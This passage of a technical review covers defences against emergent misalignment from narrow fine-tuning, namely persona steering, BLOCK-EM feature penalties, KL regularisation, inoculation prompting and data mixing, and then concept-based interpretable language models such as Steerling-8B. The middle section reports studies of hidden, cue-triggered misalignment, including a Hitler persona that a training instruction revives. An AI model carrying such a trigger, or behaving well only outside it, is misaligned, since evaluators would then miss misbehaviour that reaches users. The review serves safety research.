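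Preventative steering seems to do little damage to general ability when the model learns from fixed examples. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that Chen and Arditi favoured it because models kept their capabilities, but didn't test whether the models still refused harmful requests. This omission is serious because a model could keep its test scores, write coherently and show no sign of the trait, yet still become easier to misuse.

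### Holding the misaligned features in place

Preventative steering requires someone to name the trait first. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) instead looks inside the model for the features responsible for unwanted behaviour, then adds a penalty for strengthening them during fine-tuning. This is a form of concept-level regularisation, with concepts taken from a sparse autoencoder.

The search starts from a model that has already gone wrong. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, to give incorrect financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. They then compared it with the original in three stages:

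1. Run both models on 44 general prompts and measure how much each feature's average activation differs between them. Keep the features that rose or fell the most.
2. Test whether each of these features affects behaviour. Pushing the original model along the feature's direction should make it misaligned, and pushing the misaligned model the opposite way should repair it.
3. Adjust the strength of the push for each surviving feature so that the model's answers remain coherent, then rank the features by how much misalignment they cause and repair.

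This left 20 features. The second stage matters because a feature can change during fine-tuning without affecting behaviour. Choosing features only by how much they changed gave weaker protection than the full search, and penalising random features did not reproduce its effect.

The new training run starts again from the original model, with this loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \operatorname{mean}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{orig}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^{\text{orig}} - z_k)^2\Big]$$

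Here $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{orig}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The set $K^+$ contains the features whose activation rose with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those whose activation fell. The mean is over the words of the training answers.

Suppose a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 0.5 in the original model. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.7, the penalty is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If fine-tuning lowers it to 0.2, there is no penalty, because that change moves away from misalignment. Dreyer and colleagues' gradient penalty discouraged a network from using a concept, whereas this one discourages the network from representing it more strongly than it did before fine-tuning.

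Without the penalty, the finance model gave misaligned answers to 40% of a separate set of general prompts. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$ this fell to 21%, and with $\lambda = 100{,}000$ to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Much of that incoherence seems to come from the layers after the penalised one. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its usual level.

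The 20 features also worked outside finance. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused them for fine-tuning in six domains at $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models were trained to give narrow bad advice, and they did so about 4% less often in relative terms.

That is encouraging because it suggests that different kinds of bad training data strengthen some of the same features. A developer would need to produce one misaligned model to find these features, but wouldn't need to anticipate every bad dataset.

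### When misalignment returns

All these results come from a single pass through 5,900 training examples. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for why misalignment returned. One is that the features changed meaning, which they think is less likely, partly because the sparse autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations well. Another is that later layers learned to work around the penalty, but misalignment also returned when they froze those layers.

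The evidence favours the remaining explanation, that the model began to represent the misaligned behaviour with other features in the same layer or before it. When the researchers replaced that layer's activations with the original model's at each word the relapsed model produced, misalignment disappeared. They also repeated their search on the relapsed model and found new features that could steer its behaviour. Penalising these along with the original 20 kept misalignment consistently lower.

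Optimising a network against a concept read-out can make the read-out unreliable. For BLOCK-EM, low activations in the 20 features are therefore good evidence of safety after a short training run but weaker evidence after a long one. Deleting a concept direction while earlier layers keep training carries the same risk.

### How the defences compare

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with several defences that don't use concepts. KL regularisation penalises the model when its word probabilities move away from the original model's. Data mixing adds harmless examples to the training set. In their best version, 5% of extra examples came from a general dataset, chosen because an aligned model gave the answers a high probability and misaligned models didn't. They removed refusals because too many of them made the model incoherent.

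The experiments used Qwen models of two sizes, fine-tuned on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table gives the average percentage of misaligned answers over the four datasets. A lower percentage is better on general questions, but a high percentage on questions from the training domain means the model still learned the narrow behaviour it was trained on.

| Defence | Small model, general | Small model, training domain | Large model, general | Large model, training domain |
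|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| KL regularisation | 1.6 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

Preventative steering prevented more broad misalignment than the other defences, but on average it also stopped much of the narrow learning, though this effect varied widely between datasets. In the small model, steering barely changed the rate of insecure coding (51.3%, against 51.6% without a defence) but cut bad legal advice from 22.7% to 3.9%. This makes sense if giving bad advice in conversation is close to what the "evil" vector represents and writing flawed code is not.

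Few people would regret the loss of bad legal advice. Kaczér and colleagues include it because a good defence should change how far a lesson spreads, not whether the model can learn it. They also tested three harmless tasks:

- **Redefined arithmetic.** The model had to simplify expressions in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings.
- **Faroese.** The model answered questions about texts in a language that it had probably seen little of.
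- **School mathematics.** The model learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model produces itself.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The arithmetic figures are averages over the three versions with altered symbols.

| Defence | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0 | 66.3 |
| None | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| Preventative steering | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
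| KL regularisation | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Harmless data | 35.7 | 40.3 | 91.3 |

(For mathematics, the harmless examples were a random sample.)

KL regularisation prevented the model from learning the new arithmetic at all, because it penalises any change in the outputs and reading + as × requires large changes. Preventative steering targets one direction, so it did not interfere with this task. It also improved the Faroese score. The gain held across five runs, but its cause is unknown.

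Steering failed with reinforcement learning, which developers now use for much of their training. The model ended up worse at mathematics than before training. With a weaker vector, at a strength of 1 instead of 5, it learned nothing and scored 66.0%. This may be because the model writes its own training answers while the vector distorts its activations, so it produces few good answers to learn from. The test used a small model with 3 billion parameters and three runs per setting, but the drop is too large to ignore.

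Most of the other scores come from single runs, so small gaps between methods mean little.

A defence can also look selective because it stops everything from spreading. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, avoid this problem by training on data with two habits, one wanted and one unwanted, that both spread. In one of their nine set-ups, they trained the model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to start answering everything in French without becoming misaligned.

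On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs of the four existing methods tested. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects the unwanted concept out of the activations during training, did less well, and KL regularisation did worst. In three set-ups, no prompt could reliably bring out the unwanted behaviour. Preventative steering worked in two of these, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, slightly behind concept ablation.

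The researchers' own method replaces the vector with a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach these weights during fine-tuning and discard them afterwards. On average, this gave better trade-offs than the older methods, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

All three groups that proposed a new method found that it beat preventative steering overall. Kaczér and colleagues preferred their selected data, Riché and colleagues preferred their extra weights, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM gave a better trade-off across their six domains. No study here compares the three new methods with each other. Each group's results for methods it didn't invent are probably more trustworthy, and in those results Kaczér and Riché broadly agree that preventative steering protects well but interferes somewhat with what the model learns, and that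 KL regularisation interferes more.

### Bad behaviour behind a cue

These comparisons mostly use general questions to measure misalignment. A model could pass such a test and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its training data. There was some sign of this in the original experiment, where the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked coding.

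Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common defences remove the misalignment or only hide it. They studied three interventions: mixing harmless data into the training set, training on harmless data afterwards, and rewording the training prompts to make the bad behaviour acceptable, which includes inoculation prompting. None of them uses concept directions. They left out preventative steering and KL regularisation because developers don't commonly use them in production.

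The table shows some of the results as percentages of misaligned answers. The first three rows are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1.

| Intervention | Cue in the test prompt | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes, mixed with 80% harmless recipes | A fishing trip | 0 | 8.7 |
| Insecure code, mixed with 80% harmless chat | A request to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
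| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | A request to answer as a Python string | Near 0 | 0.4 |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | A mention of preparing a class | Near 0 | 7.1 |

The fish row covers a single question, in which the user is bored on a fishing trip. The same question about a road trip never produced a misaligned answer. When the cue was present, the models showed the same broad misalignment as undefended ones, and it extended beyond fish and code.

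Inoculation prompting could leave a model with cues that trigger the unwanted behaviour and that nobody would think to test. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without a defence, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same formatting as those 90 answers. They then trained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models never or almost never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but they nearly always did when given the training instruction. Some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

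The interventions still helped. Later training on harmless data left very little misalignment even with the cue, and the teaching effect was almost absent in GPT-4o. Inoculation also left less misalignment when the model trained on answers it had written itself or on answers that included reasoning. But these results weaken the case for Kaczér and colleagues' preferred defence, a form of data mixing. A low misalignment score on general questions doesn't show that a model trained this way is safe when a user asks for code.

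It is unclear whether preventative steering has the same problem. The best evidence comes from Grant and colleagues, who varied the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation). After training with steering, most of the remaining evil answers disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from the training data. The part of the trait that survived steering was therefore largely tied to the training context, the pattern Dubiński and colleagues warn about.

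Steering must do more than turn the vector into a cue, though, because a random vector would be an equally good cue but gave almost no protection. Users can't type a vector into a prompt, but persona vectors come from the model's responses to prompts, so a prompt could push the activations in much the same direction and might bring the trait back. Researchers could test this by giving steered models the kinds of prompts that revived the Hitler persona.

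BLOCK-EM needs a similar check. Its penalty deliberately lets the model keep giving bad financial advice, but its evaluation uses general prompts, which can't show whether a question about money would also bring out the broader misalignment.

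## Can a language model be built around concepts from the start?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A strict bottleneck with a short concept list passes on too little information for this. With $k$ yes-or-no concepts, the label predictor receives one of at most $2^k$ combinations, so ten concepts allow at most 1,024 different predictions. If the concepts "sport", "football" and "formal tone" are all present, "goal" becomes more likely than "oven", but the model would predict the same next token for every formal football report, whether the correct token is a player's name, a score or a comma.

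Designers respond by making the list of concepts much longer and by letting some unlabelled information reach the output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did both in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). It has 33,732 labelled concepts, another 101,196 discovered during training, and a remainder for any information these miss. The Steerling results below come from its developers at Guide Labs.

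### Labelling a trillion tokens

Nobody could label concepts by hand in a dataset of this size, so other models did it in three steps:

1. Mistral-Small, an existing language model, read 44 million short passages and tagged each with its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. Mistral-Small rated how coherent each group was, named the roughly 63,000 that passed, and helped to merge near-duplicates.
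3. A smaller network learned from 2.3 million of these passages, then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training data.

Almost all the resulting concepts are topics, but about 80 are tones and 38 are kinds of reference to demographic groups. By a rough calculation, the third step took 2% to 3% as much computing as training Steerling.

However, the labels are imprecise. Mistral-Small rated how clearly the concept was present for each final label, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 1 was the lowest score. The developers counted a score of 2 as a success, although the instructions defined it as a weak or tangential connection.

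A study with people tested the concept names. Nine people read lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, but they didn't see the label. They recognised a concept in 55% of cases and judged the list incoherent in 17%. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, people rated how well various names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts. This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled text, but the study didn't test whether Steerling's units learned those meanings.

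### A layer that adds up to the original

Steerling's concept layer sits just before the output. It splits the activations $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Each concept has a learned vector and a strength between 0 and 1. The named part $\hat{k}$ is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its strength, and $\hat{u}$ is the same sum for the discovered concepts. The remainder is $\varepsilon$. Because the output layer is linear, each part contributes separately to a token's score.

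Suppose $h = (3, 2)$, the named concept "cooking" has strength 0.9 and vector $(2, 0)$, and a discovered concept has strength 0.5 and vector $(1, 2)$. The remainder is $(3, 2) - (1.8, 0) - (0.5, 1) = (0.7, 1)$. If the output weights for "oven" are $(1, 0.5)$, its score is 4.0. Cooking contributes 1.8, the discovered concept 1.0 and the remainder 1.2.

The contributions add up exactly for any choice of concepts, because the remainder contains whatever the concepts leave out. When all three parts reach the output, their sum is the original $h$. The layer therefore describes the activations without limiting the information in them, unlike the bottleneck in an ordinary CBM.

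Training has to make the description useful, so Steerling's developers randomly dropped some of the remainder to keep the model from depending on it too heavily. When they left the remainder out of a smaller model entirely, performance fell enough that they decided to keep it.

In the finished base model, named and discovered concepts together accounted for 88% of the size of the contributions to a token's score. In the "oven" example, they account for 70%, with the only named concept contributing 45%. A person still has to work out what the discovered concepts mean, as with features from a sparse autoencoder.

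A later stage of training limited each prediction to the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones. A list of the resulting 160 concepts is much easier to read than one of 134,928, but it is five times as long as the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended for explanations.

### Four losses

The training loss has four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{indep}}$$

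The first term trains Steerling, a diffusion language model, to write by filling in hidden tokens. Most language models instead predict the next token. Steerling works on blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order.

The second term teaches the named concepts. A label applies to a whole passage and doesn't say which words express the concept, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once among the hidden tokens:

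$$p = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

If the concept's strength at three hidden tokens is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, then $p = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.78$.

Madsen and colleagues report a concept loss of 0.002 on held-out text, but this is weak evidence that Steerling recognises concepts well, because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. The labelling network found about eight concepts per passage in its own evaluation. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also score 0.002 after rounding.

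The third term trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what remains of $h$ after subtracting the named concepts labelled as present. The fourth penalises correlation between the named and discovered parts, so that they don't duplicate each other. This penalty is linear, so the discovered part can still carry information about a named concept in a non-linear form. The measured overlap also grew from 1.55 to 2.86 after the developers trained Steerling to follow instructions.

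To limit leakage, the developers initially replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training. They reduced this to half of the time during the main run, and to none by the end of the next stage. From then on, the named units had to help predict text as well as match their labels, as in a jointly trained CBM. The developers acknowledge the risk of leakage, giving the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender, but none of their four interpretability measures tests for it directly.

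To test whether concepts promote suitable words, the researchers listed the tokens whose scores each sampled concept's vector raised most. Mistral-Small then rated how well those tokens fitted the concept's name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. Mistral-Small had also named the concepts, so human ratings would be more convincing.

### What the concepts cost in accuracy

The developers trained Steerling on about 1.2 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web text and questions and answers generated from it. This took 320 graphics processors about 21 days. After this run, the model was weak at mathematics and code, and its general knowledge had declined during the second half. The developers blamed the decline on hiding too much of the text. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code and fewer hidden tokens, raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics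 problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%.

The table compares the resulting base model's scores, in percent, with those of open models of similar size from 2023 to 2025. HellaSwag tests common-sense sentence completion, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
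| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling as within about 10% of these models on average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This is roughly right for the average of all six models, but the four strongest lead Steerling by 8 to 16 points. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, compared with 45.4% for five similar models.

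These comparisons can't show how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the other models also differ from Steerling in their data and training methods. A fair test would compare Steerling with an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept layer. The developers trained such pairs only at smaller scales. They say the experiments cover three orders of magnitude of compute, but the compute budgets they list span a factor of 31 for the models with concepts and 17 for those without.

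From these pairs they conclude that concepts impose "a small, fixed" offset on scaling rather than a growing penalty. But the fitted curves have different exponents, so the relative difference in loss can't be fixed. For models that predict the next token, loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.060}$ without concepts and $C^{-0.070}$ with them, where $C$ is the amount of computing. If these curves continued to hold, the models with concepts would catch up. The developers suspect that the curve is steeper partly because the concept list badly hurts the smallest models, where it accounts for 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling.

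The claim that interpretability improves with scale is also somewhat uncertain. In the small models, all four measures improved with more compute. Steerling's overlap between named and discovered concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55. This was better than the 2.16 forecast from compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 forecast by a second method, which used model size and amount of data separately and fitted the small models more closely.

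None of the main experiments tests Steerling under a distribution shift. The validation text comes from the same sources as the training text. The benchmarks measure how much ability the model kept and don't compare models with and without concepts on unfamiliar data, so they can't show that concepts made the model generalise better.

### Tracing an answer

Steerling can trace an answer by listing the concepts behind it, showing which words of the prompt mattered, and showing which training passages were similar.

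Integrated gradients scores a word in the prompt by comparing it with the special token that stands for hidden text. That token is a sensible baseline because Steerling was trained with it throughout. But the method also runs the model on blends along the path between the token and the word. The developers describe the whole path as familiar to the model, yet training used only complete tokens or the hidden-text token, not blends.

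The search for training passages measures similarity, and Madsen and colleagues say it doesn't show what caused Steerling's answers. In a test with 1,000 passages from the index, the search returned the passage itself among the top ten results 96.8% of the time, which shows only that compressing the index did little damage.

### Steering with the model's own concepts

To steer Steerling towards a concept, a user adds the concept's vector $K_c$, scaled to length 1, to the activations in several layers:

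$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\, \frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c \rVert}$$

The strength $\gamma$ varies by concept so that every concept has the same maximum effect on any token's score. Persona vectors work similarly, but researchers have to estimate them from a trained model, whereas Steerling learns $K_c$ as one of its parameters.

At the end of the main training run, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength, because the model had never been trained to respond to an added vector. The developers therefore included short training phases to teach this, with one loss for activating the added concept and another for producing words associated with it.

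They tested steering on 72 random concepts. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
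| After main training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt but produced worse text. Even after further training, steering's combined score only matched what a simple prompt had achieved with the earlier model, and prompting would probably have improved with the further training too. In a shorter controlled run, however, the steering phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 with little effect on benchmarks.

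Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" to suppress that concept made publishing words less likely, but it also made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because their output weights pointed away from the vector. Steerling therefore suppresses a concept by lowering only the scores of tokens that the concept would promote. The benchmark above doesn't measure suppression.

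### Filtering the side channel, or projecting onto concepts

Concept bottleneck large language models, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, also combine named concepts with an unlabelled path. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains that adversarial training removes concept information from that path. A detector is trained to identify the concepts from the unlabelled path, while the path is trained to make the detector fail. If this works, switching off the concept "sport" should remove sport from the text, because the unlabelled path no longer carries it.

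This can be stricter than Steerling's penalty, since a non-linear detector can find traces that a correlation misses. But even if one detector finds nothing in a path, a better one might. The concept lists were also small. Madsen and colleagues describe lists written with ChatGPT for particular datasets, such as "world", "sport", "business" and "technology" for news stories. They consider these labels good but far too narrow for a general model.

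Concept Layers, also from 2025, start with an existing model and project its activations onto a set of concepts. The simplest projection keeps only the part of the activations that lies along the concept directions. If $h = (3, 5, 1)$ and the concepts lie along the first and third axes, the result is $(3, 0, 1)$, and the later layers lose whatever the 5 represented. Adding concepts preserves more, but as in a CBM, a long enough list preserves everything even if the concepts are random. Researchers can measure exactly how much performance the projection loses by comparing the modified model with the original, whereas Steerling has no matching model without concepts.

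A model can also have a true bottleneck without labels. Gao and colleagues describe Codebook Features, a 2024 method that replaces a model's activations with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list. People then have to interpret the vectors, and the published results cover only fairly small models.

All these mechanisms are designed to make a model easier to control or interpret. None directly penalises spurious correlations, so researchers would have to measure any gain in generalisation separately.

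### Predicting concepts as well as tokens

A less invasive approach changes what the model learns to predict but not its architecture. Ordinary training treats "mum" as a wrong answer if the text says "mother". One kind of concept objective treats words with the same meaning as a single target. Suppose the text says "mother" and a model gives "mother" a probability of 0.4, "mum" 0.3 and "dog" 0.3. The ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$, while the loss on the group is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$. The group loss still penalises probability given to "dog", but not to "mum".

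*From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) lists several related objectives. Some train a model to predict a continuous representation of a concept alongside the next token, and others train it to predict phrases of several tokens as a unit. Shani reports that concept-level objectives require comparatively few resources and have improved robustness and agreement with human judgements, but that the resulting models remain opaque. Shani co-authored one of the two studies cited for those gains. *From Found to Designed* gives no figures for data efficiency.

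Concept targets might make training more data-efficient by teaching the model more per token. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with concept targets and one without, and comparing how many tokens each needs to reach the same score. The comparison should count the work of producing the targets, especially when another language model supplies them, because some of the gain may then come from that model's knowledge rather than from the use of concepts.

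### Found concepts and designed ones

Shani argues that researchers should design concepts into models, as they do with tokenisation or memory, instead of looking for them in finished models. The main evidence is that only a fraction of sparse autoencoder features recur when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. A concept built into the architecture at least has a known place where people can inspect and edit it.

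The paper contains no experiments, and it acknowledges several difficulties. People have to decide whose concepts to use, and a fixed list may erase distinctions that the model would otherwise have learned. Explicit concepts also don't automatically combine by reusable rules the way human concepts do. And giving a concept a place in the architecture doesn't prove that the model represents it there. Shani suggests borrowing the seed test from work on sparse autoencoders. For Steerling, this would mean training two copies from different random seeds and checking whether "sports" responds to the same text in both, because the concept might differ in meaning even though its name is fixed by design.

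The strongest objection concerns side channels, the paths that carry information outside the named concepts. Gao and colleagues call a model intrinsically interpretable if changing its concepts directly changes its output. They count models with side channels as intrinsically interpretable, but accept that these models' explanations match their computation less closely in exchange for greater capability.

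In Steerling, the effect of removing a concept depends on whether the model recalculates the remainder. In the "oven" example, setting "cooking" to zero lowers the score from 4.0 to 2.2 if the remainder stays fixed. If the model recalculates it, the remainder grows from $(0.7, 1)$ to $(2.5, 1)$ and the score returns to 4.0, because the information about cooking has moved from the named concept into the remainder. Steerling's steering method avoids this by changing the activations in earlier layers, but the example shows why an exact list of contributions doesn't by itself give control over the answer.
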